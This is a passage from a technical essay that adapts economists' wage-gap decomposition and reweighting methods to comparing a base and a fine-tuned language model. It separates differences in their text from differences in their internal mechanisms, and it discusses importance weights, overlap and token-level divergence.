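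Audoly, McGee and colleagues, in a 2025 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, recommend a version of averaging for settings where contributions depend on the order of calculation or fail to add up. The Shapley value is also the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, a player that never changes anything gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. The equal-shares condition gives each effect half of the interaction, but it is a convention about fairness, and no fact about the two language models supports an even split.

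Quintero and colleagues object that an average can hide a conflict. An input effect of 0.07 could be the average of 0.06 and 0.08, which are close, or of −0.04 and +0.18, which have opposite signs. A researcher would want to know which, and can't tell from the average. The average is also the input effect for a model that nobody has trained, one whose feature strength on every reply is halfway between B's and F's.

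Another game-theoretic method has the same weakness. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, uses the Owen value, which extends the Shapley value to players that form groups. The characteristics form one group and the change in the prediction rule forms another, so the first stage of the method averages the two orders. Koh applied it to the body mass index of 730 men in the UK and 1,864 in the US, using the abundance of 53 kinds of gut bacteria as the characteristics. Average body mass index was 0.53 lower in the UK. The method attributes 81% of that difference to a different relationship between bacteria and body mass index, and 19% to differences in the bacteria. Because these percentages are averages over the two orders, they don't show whether the orders agree.

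Another option is a *pooled* reference that belongs to neither group. An economist might take a weighted average of the men's and women's pay scales, or fit one regression to everybody. For two language models, a researcher could give B's strengths weight 1 − w and F's strengths weight w. In the reversal example, the input effect is then −0.04 + 0.22w, so the choice of w can put it anywhere from −0.04 to +0.18, with zero at about w = 0.18. In wage studies, the pooled pay scale is sometimes meant to represent pay in a market without discrimination, so economists can debate which pooled scale represents that best. Fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent. A checkpoint saved partway through training would be a real model with its own response to each text, but the researcher would still have to decide which checkpoint to use.

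Researchers can also report the interaction as a third number. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, a paper on causal effects that pass through intermediate variables, isolates the same combination of four outcomes as a "mediated interaction". In the reversal example, the three numbers are an input effect of −0.04, a mechanism effect of 0.02 and an interaction of 0.22. Anyone who also knows the starting average of 0.10 can recover all four measurements from them.

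The three-part report still has a reference, because it measures both effects starting from B reading its own text. Starting from F and undoing the fine-tuning would give an input effect of −0.18, a mechanism effect of −0.24 and an interaction of 0.22. Only the interaction is the same in both directions. It is also larger than the whole gap of 0.20, so the report can't sensibly be used to work out what share of the gap is due to text. The lack of a clear share is accurate here, because neither change would have done much alone.

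Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report the split with each model as the reference. For language models, printing all four averages is just as easy and lets readers calculate whichever split they need.

### A causal argument for one order

The remedies so far treat the text and the model symmetrically, but the two play different causal roles. A model's weights affect its activations both directly and through the text it writes, so the text is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect.

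Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, gives general definitions for this situation. The *natural direct effect* changes the cause while leaving the mediator as it would have been without the change. The *natural indirect effect* leaves the cause alone and gives the mediator the value it would have had after the change. If the cause is the switch from B's weights to F's, the definitions become

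- natural direct effect: m(F, T<sub>B</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>)
- natural indirect effect: m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>)

In the original hedging example, the direct and indirect effects are 0.04 and 0.20, which do not add up to the total of 0.40. Pearl proves that the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here that indirect effect comes from starting with F and replacing its text with B's, which gives 0.14 − 0.50 = −0.36. Subtracting this from 0.04 gives 0.40. The causal argument therefore gives a mechanism effect of 0.04, measured on the base model's text, and assigns the remaining 0.36 to the path through text. *On the sensitivity of wage gap decompositions* (Huber and Solovyeva, 2018) writes the gender wage gap in the same form, as a direct effect at one group's characteristics plus an indirect effect.

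This reading requires strong assumptions when the data are wages. Economists usually control for education and occupation, which people acquire after birth and which may share causes with wages, such as family background. In *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps*, Huber (2015) shows that conventional decompositions amount to a mediation model that is probably too simple, so they may have no causal meaning. According to Huber and Solovyeva, a causal reading of the standard method requires that sex be as good as random, that characteristics be as good as random among people of the same sex, and that wages depend linearly on the characteristics. They applied five methods with different assumptions to US survey data on wages in 2000 and found that the explained and unexplained parts were generally unstable across methods.

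Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised trial in which each person receives both treatments cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Measuring the natural direct effect requires giving a patient the drug while holding their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. A trial that randomises only the drug never creates that combination.

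A researcher can create the corresponding combination for a language model by saving B's replies and running F on them. Neither model keeps any state from earlier runs. Researchers usually estimate these effects by assuming that unmeasured influences on the mediator are unrelated to unmeasured influences on the outcome, an assumption that *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes as independent errors. The random draws that select tokens affect the activations only through the text. The prompt influences both the reply and the activations, so each reply must stay with the prompt that produced it.

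Treating the text as a single mediator hides a feedback loop. During generation, the activations at one token help determine the next token, which then affects later activations. Suppose fine-tuning strengthened the hedging feature, and this made the model write more hedges. The extra hedges would count towards the indirect effect, even though a change in the feature itself caused them. A large indirect effect therefore does not show that fine-tuning left the feature's computation unchanged.

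The argument also doesn't settle which model to start from. Fine-tuning turned B into F, which is some reason to start from B. Wage studies don't have this reason, because neither sex is an earlier version of the other. But a company that already uses F may want to know what returning to B would change, and then F is the natural starting point. The four possible differences are useful for different practical questions.

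| Question | Difference | Original example | Reversal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| If F takes over from B in reading an archive of B's replies, how much does the average change? | m(F, T<sub>B</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| If B reads F's replies in place of its own, how much does the average change? | m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| How do the two models differ on the text that F writes? | m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
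| How much of F's average depends on F reading its own replies and not B's? | m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(F, T<sub>B</sub>) | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The causal order can understate new behaviour, which is a serious drawback for a safety review. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin. Similarly, if fine-tuning causes a feature to activate only on a new kind of text, the natural direct effect is small or zero, because that text is rare or absent in T<sub>B</sub>. In the reversal example, fine-tuning created a full-strength response to caveats, but the natural direct effect is only 0.02. The mechanism effect on T<sub>F</sub> is 0.24, which shows the change much more clearly. A researcher looking for new behaviour should measure the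 mechanism effect on both texts, whichever order gives the better causal account of the gap.

### Dividing an effect among individual characteristics

A researcher who measures an input effect of 0.20 will often want to know which property of the text produced it. F might write more caveats, longer replies or more bulleted lists. Attributing an effect to its causes is difficult when several properties of the text influence one feature, or when several features jointly influence one outcome, such as the probability of the next token. Measuring separate features doesn't raise this difficulty, because each feature has its own average strength and can have its own four measurements.

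Even with linear models, dividing the unexplained part between intercepts and slopes can give arbitrary answers. In the blood-pressure example with K as the reference, the unexplained +0.4 consists of +10.4 from the difference in intercepts and −10 from the difference in body-mass slopes. If the researcher instead measures body mass as the excess over an index of 25, the intercepts contribute +0.4 and the slopes contribute nothing, even though the populations and the total are unchanged.

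Methods for nonlinear models can attribute a mechanism change to a property when the mechanism has not changed. In their 2025 paper, Quintero and colleagues examine functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a constant plus a separate part for each characteristic and each combination of characteristics. Every part except the constant must average zero over a chosen population. Their simplest example can be adapted to hedging. Suppose both models respond identically, and the feature's total strength in a reply is the number of brief hedges plus the number of full caveats. Let the replies average 2 brief hedges in T<sub>B</sub> and 5 in T<sub>F</sub>, with the same average number of full caveats in both.

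When functional ANOVA is applied to each model with its own text, the brief-hedge part is the number of hedges minus 2 for B and minus 5 for F. On any given reply, F's part is 3 lower, so the method gives a mechanism effect of −3 for brief hedges. F's constant is 3 higher, which cancels this exactly and makes the total mechanism effect zero, as it should be. But someone who looked only at brief hedges would conclude that fine-tuning had weakened the response to them. The researchers show that accumulated local effects, a technique that builds each part from a function's slopes, makes a similar mistake when two characteristics are multiplied together.

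Both errors arise because the parts depend on the population used to define them. Quintero and colleagues show that a technique whose parts do not depend on the population never makes this mistake. They also show that dependence leads to misattribution when the characteristics are discrete, and they conjecture the same for continuous ones. A researcher comparing two language models can avoid the error by defining the parts for both models on one fixed body of text, such as an equal mixture of T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub>. Models that respond identically then get identical parts. If the models differ, the sizes of the parts still depend on the chosen text.

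Dividing the input effect among caveats, length and format brings back the problem of order, because changing these properties in a different order can give a different result when they interact. In its second stage, Koh's method averages over all the possible orders, of which there are six for three properties. This requires hybrid cases that take some characteristics from one group and the rest from the other, and the data do not determine how to combine them. Koh matches people across the two groups to minimise the total squared difference between their standardised characteristics, then swaps characteristics within the matched pairs. A different matching rule could give different contributions when the characteristics interact.

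In the study of gut bacteria, the two largest contributions, +0.076 and −0.065, came from two kinds of bacteria and nearly cancelled each other. The total effect of all 53 kinds was only −0.100. The hybrids also violated a constraint that measurements from real people satisfy, so Koh had to adjust each one mathematically before using it.

A hybrid reply is even harder to construct, because no formula produces a text with F's caveats and B's length. Someone has to write it, and the rewriting may change other properties. A narrower but more practical experiment is to delete the caveats from F's replies, run both models on the edited text and compare the results with those for the originals. This measures what the caveats contribute to each model's average when the rest of the reply stays as F wrote it, but not what they would contribute in replies written by B.

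## Reweighting one model's text to stand in for the other's

If some of B's replies already resemble F's, a researcher can build a hybrid body of text without generating anything new. Giving those replies more weight in the average lets T<sub>B</sub> stand in for T<sub>F</sub>. Running B on T<sub>F</sub> is usually better, but if B can no longer be run, reweighting saved results is the only way to estimate that crossed measurement.

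### How economists reweight workers

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, studied why US wages became more unequal between 1979 and 1988. One of their questions was what 1988 wages would have looked like if workers' characteristics had stayed as they were in 1979. Their simplest illustration uses men with 12 years of schooling and 10 to 30 years of experience, of whom 47% were union members in 1979 and 35% in 1988. Making the 1988 sample match 1979's union share means counting each union member 0.47/0.35 = 1.34 times and every other worker 0.53/0.65 = 0.82 times, while leaving each worker's 1988 wage unchanged.

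With dozens of characteristics, there are too many combinations for a table of shares. DiNardo and colleagues turned the problem into one of prediction:

1. Pool the workers from both years.
2. Fit a model that predicts, from a worker's characteristics x, which year the worker comes from. They used a probit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes.
3. Give each 1988 worker the weight ψ(x) below.
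4. Recalculate the 1988 results with these weights. The change from the unweighted results is the effect of the workers' characteristics.

ψ(x) = [ Pr(1979 | x) / Pr(1988 | x) ] × [ Pr(1988) / Pr(1979) ]

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The first fraction is large for workers whose characteristics were more typical of 1979, and the second corrects for the sizes of the two samples. The probit is a classifier, so any other classifier that gives accurate probabilities would work.

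Each worker has a weight, so the same weights can be used to compute a reweighted median, spread or entire distribution, whereas the methods of Oaxaca and Blinder compare means. Plots of the whole wage distribution showed that the minimum wage compressed the lower end, especially for women. DiNardo and colleagues attributed up to 25% of the rise in the standard deviation of men's log wages, and up to 30% of the rise for women, to the falling real value of the minimum wage. Comparing only averages can also miss important differences between language models. A feature's average might rise by 0.01 because it became slightly stronger in every reply, or because it went from 0 to 1 in one reply out of a hundred, and a safety reviewer would treat those cases differently.

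The method assumes that 1988 pay rules would have been the same with a 1979 workforce. DiNardo and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how wages adjust when the mix of workers changes. A language model satisfies the corresponding assumption because running it on different text does not change its weights.

### Regression as a form of reweighting

Kline (2011), in *Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator*, proved that the regression method is a reweighting method. The regression estimate of what group 1 would earn on group 0's pay scale is a weighted average of group 0's actual wages. The implied weights are those of a classifier whose odds, Pr(group 1 | x)/Pr(group 0 | x), are linear in the characteristics.

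Suppose half of group 0's workers have 5 years of experience and earn $15 an hour, and the other half have 15 years and earn $25. To represent a group that averages 14 years, regression in effect gives them 10% and 90% of the weight, for an average wage of $24. If that group instead averages 17 years, the weights become −20% and 120%, and the estimate is $27. No mixture of these workers averages 17 years, so the negative weight shows that regression has extended the line beyond the data. DiNardo and colleagues' weights are never negative, so they cannot extrapolate in this way.

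The regression weights make the two groups' averages match exactly on every included characteristic. Kline also shows that the estimate is correct in large samples if either the wages or the odds are linear in the characteristics and no relevant characteristic is missing. In an experiment on a US job programme, the estimated gain in annual earnings was about $1,794. With a comparison group from a survey instead, the estimate was $1,701 from regression and $1,440 from reweighting with a logistic classifier. The standard errors were above $800, so this is weak evidence that regression is better.

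### The exact weight for a reply

For language models, B's replies take the place of the 1988 workers and F's replies take the place of the 1979 workers. Both models assign a probability to any reply, so a researcher who can run them needs no classifier. The weight on a reply y to a prompt x is the ratio of the two probabilities, which is a product over the reply's tokens:

w(x, y) = F(y|x) / B(y|x) = ∏<sub>t</sub> F(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>t−1</sub>) / B(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>t−1</sub>)

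The crossed measurement is then an average over B's own replies:

m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) = E<sub>x</sub> E<sub>y∼B(·|x)</sub> [ w(x, y) s<sub>B</sub>(x, y) ]

This is exact on average, but a product of hundreds of ratios can be enormous or tiny, so a few replies can carry most of the weight. The usual measure of this problem is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses to monitor the training of language models on off-policy text. It equals the number of replies when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single reply has nearly all the weight.

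Suppose the models differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token. (A nat is a unit for logarithms of probabilities; here it means that F typically gives B's tokens about 95% of the probability that B gives them.) Over 200 tokens the difference adds up to 10 nats. The logarithm of w is a sum of many small terms, so assume that it follows a normal distribution with variance σ² when B writes the replies. Then:

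- The weights must average 1, which forces log w to have mean −σ²/2.
- That mean is −10, so σ² = 20.
- The average of w² is e<sup>σ²</sup> = e<sup>20</sup>.
- The effective share of the sample is 1 divided by the average of w², or e<sup>−20</sup>, which is about 2 in a billion.

A billion reweighted replies from B would therefore give about as precise an estimate as two replies from F. Repeating the calculation for other reply lengths and differences between the models shows where exact weights could work.

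| Difference per token | Tokens | Total difference | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 20 | 1 nat | 14% |
| 0.05 nats | 50 | 2.5 nats | 0.7% |
| 0.05 nats | 200 | 10 nats | 0.0000002% |
| 0.005 nats | 200 | 1 nat | 14% |

Real weights need not be log-normal, but they can also produce a very small effective sample size. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) saved Llama 3.3 70B's replies to 4,961 prompts from a public chat site, then reweighted them to represent other configurations. The effective sample size was 0.7% of the replies when the target was a larger Llama model and 0.6% when it was the same model with a different system prompt, or about 30 replies each. When the target was the same model with the same system prompt, the weights should all have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that tokens were mismatched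 or that the service did not compute the same probabilities each time.

A more basic drawback of exact weights is that they require F's probabilities for B's replies. Anyone who can run F to get those can usually also sample replies from it. If B is also available, they can run it on F's replies directly instead of reweighting B's.

### When the texts barely overlap

Reweighting requires *overlap*, meaning that text likely under F must have a realistic chance of appearing under B. A language model usually gives every token some probability, so overlap holds in principle. But many text-generation programs discard unlikely tokens before each draw. If the program that generated T<sub>B</sub> did this, some of F's ordinary replies can have probability zero under this sampling, and they will never appear however many replies are drawn from B.

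More often, overlap fails in practice. In the 200-token example, only about 4 in a million of B's replies have a weight as large as that of a typical reply by F. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Its weights will then average around 0.1 instead of the expected 1, because the replies with huge weights are missing. Researchers commonly divide the weights by their sum, which hides this warning sign. The computed effective sample size can also be too high, since it is never below 1 and reflects only the sampled replies.

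No weighting of T<sub>B</sub> can reveal how B would respond to a stock phrase that only F writes.

Overlap can be poor even if one model wrote all the text. *Best-of-N* sampling generates N replies and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) imitates this selection by reweighting stored replies to school mathematics problems. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

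### Milder weights and their biases

Most remedies make the weights less extreme but bias the estimate. To compare them, suppose B opens 10% of its replies with a one-token warning and F opens 50% that way, but the models continue identically after any given opening. Every reply has 200 tokens. A caution feature averages 1 over replies that open with a warning and 0 over all others, whichever model processes them. The gap of 0.40 between the feature's averages on F's and B's replies is then entirely an input effect. Exact weights are 5 for replies with a warning and 0.56 for the rest, and they work well here, with an effective share of 36%.

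| Weights on B's replies | Estimate of m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) | Apparent mechanism effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 | 0 |
| Exact, but none above 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Token by token | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted for length | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Based on topic and length | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Based on whether there is a warning | 0.50 | 0 |

The researcher subtracts the estimate from m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) to get the mechanism effect, so any difference in the text that the weights don't reproduce counts as a change in the model.

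*Clipping* sets a maximum weight. This reduces the influence of the replies most typical of F, which pulls the estimate back towards B's average on its own text. Clipping may also fail to stabilise the result. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reweighted the records of 500 hospital patients to estimate how patients would have fared under treatment chosen by a language model. It capped the ratio for each treatment step at 20. The cap affected 89% of the steps for an unmodified language model, but the effective sample size was still only 2.1 patients, and one patient had 63% of the total weight.

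**Weighting token by token** multiplies each token's result by that token's own ratio and ignores the ratios of earlier tokens. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes it as the standard approximation in training, where it gives more stable updates. It has a serious flaw for measurement, because it uses F's probabilities only for the latest token, and B still wrote everything before it. In the example, the opening token gets the right weight, but the other 199 tokens have a ratio of 1, so the estimate barely moves from 0.10.

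A better version weights the activation at token t by the product of the first t ratios, because the activation depends only on the text up to that point. This introduces no bias, and a researcher could use it to study the first 20 tokens of each reply, where the effective share is still at least 14% in the log-normal example.

Another approach takes the T-th root of a T-token reply's weight to keep long replies from getting extreme weights. *VESPO* (2026) shows that this gives the same weight to replies whose true weights differ greatly. If the log ratio averages 0.05 per token, the true weight is 2.7 for a 20-token reply and about 22,000 for a 200-token reply, but taking the root gives both a weight of 1.05.

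**Weighting on a few traits.** A researcher can choose traits Z, such as topic, length and format, and train a classifier to predict from them which model wrote a reply. The method is then the same as DiNardo and colleagues'. The weights are milder, because two models can never differ more in a summary of their text than in the text itself. The estimate converges to F's mix of traits combined with B's average response to its own replies with those traits, so its error is

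E<sub>Z∼T<sub>F</sub></sub> { E[s<sub>B</sub> | Z, F wrote the reply] − E[s<sub>B</sub> | Z, B wrote the reply] }.

The braces contain B's response to whatever still differs between the texts when the traits match. The error can be positive or negative. It is zero if the chosen traits capture every difference that affects the feature, but the researcher can't confirm this without running B on some of F's replies.

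Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, created this error deliberately. They trained an algorithm to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input, then applied it in Maryland, where people have more schooling. Their method attributed much of the drop in performance to a changed relationship between characteristics and employment, when in fact the missing characteristic, education, had changed. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Feng and colleagues likewise list missing predictors among the possible reasons for a large conditional shift.

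A high effective sample size does not show that the weights are right, since weights that all equal 1 have a perfect effective sample size but correct nothing. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights so that they depended only on a quality score from another language model. This raised the effective sample size from below 1% to between 82% and 95% for the configurations that differed from the original. But the reweighted replies ranked only 47% of pairs of configurations correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while scoring fresh replies from each configuration ranked 94% correctly.

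Landesberg and Narayan blame low *coverage*. Coverage is the share of saved replies that count as typical of the target model, meaning that their average log probability per token under that model is within the range that contains 90% of the model's own replies. Coverage was between 19% and 49%, and they advise against relying on saved replies when it is below 70%. Their formula suggests that low coverage was only part of the problem. For the changed system prompt, coverage of 49% would by itself raise the minimum standard error by a factor of about 1.3, but they report a total factor of 60. Most of that increase must come from replies that count as typical but have the wrong relative frequencies.

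### Comparing the models only where their texts overlap

Cai and colleagues avoid extreme weights by changing the question. They compare two populations on a *shared distribution* S, which concentrates on cases that are reasonably common in both. If p and q are the probabilities of a case in the two populations, its probability in S is proportional to pq/(p + q). Their formula was designed for an algorithm's errors, but it carries over to two language models:

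m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) = { m(B, S) − m(B, T<sub>B</sub>) } + { m(F, S) − m(B, S) } + { m(F, T<sub>F</sub>) − m(F, S) }

The middle term is a mechanism effect on shared text. The outer terms are input effects. One is the effect on B of switching from B's text to the shared text, and the other is the effect on F of switching from the shared text to F's text.

To estimate m(B, S), a researcher weights each of B's replies by q/(p + q), the probability that a classifier trained on equal numbers of replies would assign to F. To estimate m(F, S), the researcher weights each of F's replies by p/(p + q). The weights lie between 0 and 1, so none can become enormous. In the 200-token example, the effective share rises from 2 in a billion to almost 4%, so 1,000 replies from each model are worth about 38. In the example of opening warnings, 21% of the shared text has a warning, and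 the three terms are 0.11, 0 and 0.29, where the 0 is the correct value for the mechanism effect.

This stability has drawbacks. When the models write very differently, S consists mostly of borderline replies that are unusual for both. S also gives more weight to prompts that the two models answer similarly. Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions of S led to similar conclusions on their data, but every definition leaves out text that only one model writes. Suppose a feature activates only in F and only on F's new stock phrase. The phrase is absent from S, so the whole gap is counted in the last term and looks like an input effect. Restricting the comparison to S can therefore hide a mechanism effect completely, unlike omitted traits, which often exaggerate it.

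The sizes of the first and last terms are still useful. Cai and colleagues trained another employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. Most of the drop in performance was in the last term, which covers people unlike those in the training data, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data only overrepresented young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. In a model comparison, a large last term is a reason to examine the text that only F writes.

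### When reweighting is worth using

A researcher who can run both models and has the prompts should take the crossed measurements rather than reweight. Landesberg and Narayan recommend fresh replies even though scoring them costs money, and recording activations avoids that expense because it needs no human judges. Reweighting is still useful in a few situations.

- **Models that no longer run.** A company may have withdrawn B and kept only its replies and feature strengths. Trait weights can then give a rough estimate of m(B, T<sub>F</sub>).
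- **Stored activations.** Recomputing activations for millions of conversations may cost too much, or privacy rules may have required the company to delete the text and keep only summaries such as topic and length.
- **Logs of real traffic.** Last year's users and this year's users asked different things, so the prompts differ as well as the models. Weights based only on the prompts can match the two years' questions. They don't involve a product over the reply's tokens, so they are often much milder.
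- **Effects of a single trait.** DiNardo and colleagues estimated the effect of unionisation by changing the union share among workers with the same other characteristics. A researcher could similarly reweight B's replies so that bulleted lists are as common as in F's replies on the same topics. This avoids writing hybrid replies, although the result still depends on the order in which the researcher changes the traits.

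Mixing T<sub>B</sub> and T<sub>F</sub> to train a crosscoder is a separate use of weights, because it changes what the dictionary learns.

### A procedure with checks

The following steps are a proposal for estimating m(B, T<sub>F</sub>) from B's saved replies.

1. Choose the traits before looking at the feature's results. Compute them from the text with the same program for both models. Activations from the two models must not be among the traits, because a classifier could then recognise the model by its mechanism.
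2. Train the classifier on equal numbers of replies from each model, and compute weights for replies that it was not trained on. If it identifies the author almost perfectly, stop, because the replies do not overlap enough.
3. Before rescaling the weights, check that they average about 1. Report the effective sample size and the largest weight's share of the total.
4. Compare the weighted replies with T<sub>F</sub> on every trait, including some that the classifier did not use. A remaining difference in an unused trait is a warning that the mechanism effect may include differences in text.
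5. Check length separately. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes weights that favoured replies which stopped early, even though the two models in the test were identical. The weighted average length was 25.9 tokens too short, and a correction reduced the error to 0.13 tokens. With exact weights, the product must include the probability of ending the reply.
6. Split B's replies at random and reweight one half to match the other. The weights should be close to 1 and the estimated effect close to zero.
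7. Repeat the estimate with different traits and different maximum weights. If the mechanism effect shrinks steadily as the researcher adds traits, much of it was probably a difference in text.
8. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts and retraining the classifier each time. Lee et al. note that their own intervals leave out the uncertainty from retraining.
9. If B can still read even a few hundred of F's replies, compare its actual average with the reweighted estimate. This is the only check in the list that directly tests for missing traits.

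## Text the model writes for itself

Small differences between two models multiply from token to token, so weights on whole replies become extreme, and a small change in next-token probabilities can make F's replies very different from B's. F also takes its own reply as input while generating it, and there is some evidence that fine-tuned models process their own text differently from text by other models. If they do, the effect of changing the text depends on which model processes it.

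### How one token can change a whole reply

Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Both models start their reply with either "Yes" or "It" (as in "It depends"). Given the same first word, they assign the same probabilities to every later token. Every reply is 200 tokens long, and the numbers are made up.

| First token | Share of B's replies | Share of F's replies | Hedged tokens in the reply |
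|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| "It" | 20% | 80% | 44% |

On average, 12% of B's tokens and 36% of F's tokens are hedged. If the hedging feature has strength 1 on hedged tokens and 0 on all others in both models, its average strength triples, and the whole increase is an input effect. Yet fine-tuning changed the probabilities at only one of 200 positions.

The usual measure of the difference between two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(F‖B), which is the average of ln(F's probability / B's probability) over text that F writes. At the first token it is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83 nats, and at every other token it is zero. The average over the reply is about 0.004 nats per token, which would make the models look almost identical.

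For whole replies, the divergences at individual tokens add up. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

D(F‖B) = Σ<sub>t</sub> E<sub>F</sub>[ D( F(·|x, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>t−1</sub>) ‖ B(·|x, y<sub>1</sub>…y<sub>t−1</sub>) ) ],

where E<sub>F</sub> averages over beginnings that F wrote. Suppose the models differ by 0.5 nats at 2% of positions and agree perfectly everywhere else. Over a 1,000-token reply, that is 20 × 0.5 = 10 nats, the same total that made exact reweighting hopeless in the earlier 200-token example.

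Real replies contain forks like the one in the table. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for them in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They took one reply to each question and, at each token, substituted the alternatives that had a probability of at least 5%. They had the model finish each altered reply 30 times, recorded the final answers, and tested for abrupt changes in the mix of answers. Across seven tasks with 30 questions each, the share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. In one reply, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named the wrong actress and the final answers shifted abruptly to her. Some forks occurred at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket.

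A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when its weights stay the same and it always takes the most probable token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines ran one Qwen model this way 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different replies. They differed because the load on a server affects the order in which it adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that numerical differences of this kind changed the length of a small reasoning model's responses by up to 9,000 tokens. A researcher who wants both models to read the same reply should therefore save it rather than generate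 it again.

### Next-token probabilities on the same text

Several studies have run a base model and a fine-tuned model on the fine-tuned model's replies and compared their next-token probabilities. Both models read the same text, T<sub>F</sub>, so any difference in these probabilities is a mechanism effect on T<sub>F</sub>.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The chat model always chose its most probable token, and the researchers checked where that token ranked in the base model's predictions. It ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The share outside the top three was similarly small in two other pairs of 7B models. The tokens at these positions were mostly stylistic or safety-related, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts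 usually ranked first in the base model too.

Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write like an assistant. But two models that agree at 77.7% of positions can still write very different replies. If disagreements were spread evenly, the base model B would on average depart from F's reply at the fourth or fifth token. Disagreements are more common near the start, so B would tend to depart even sooner. The models agree more later in the reply, at least partly because B is given a beginning that F wrote. B can answer fluently after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", although it might never have written that opening itself.

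Later studies found that the size of the shift depends on the training method. Meng and colleagues studied *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions on competition mathematics, using text that the trained versions wrote. One was trained with SimpleRL, which keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, and the other with DAPO, which is less restrictive. The base and trained models' next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. The calculation ignored unlikely tokens, but including them gave the same pattern. The differences were largest near the start of a response and rose again slightly near the end.

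Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than DAPO did in the same base model. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' method on models trained for reasoning and also found that supervised fine-tuning shifted tokens much more than reinforcement learning did. It attributes much of the extra shift to the content and presentation of the model's text, and less to its reasoning.

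Where the RLVR models differed clearly from the base model, they mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible. The trained model's first choice was in the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. Each token in F's text is therefore usually one that B might have written, which helps overlap. Over a long response, though, these small differences can add up to a text that B would almost never produce.

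### Exchanging tokens between two models

Meng and colleagues tested how much these few positions matter by having the base and trained models write a single response together. In one setup, the base model wrote the response, but the trained model drew the next token wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. In the other, the trained model wrote the response and the base model drew the tokens at those positions. The table gives the results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The counts exclude exchanges in which both models drew the same token.

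| Main writer | Source of inserted tokens | Inserted tokens per response | Accuracy of main writer alone | Accuracy with insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

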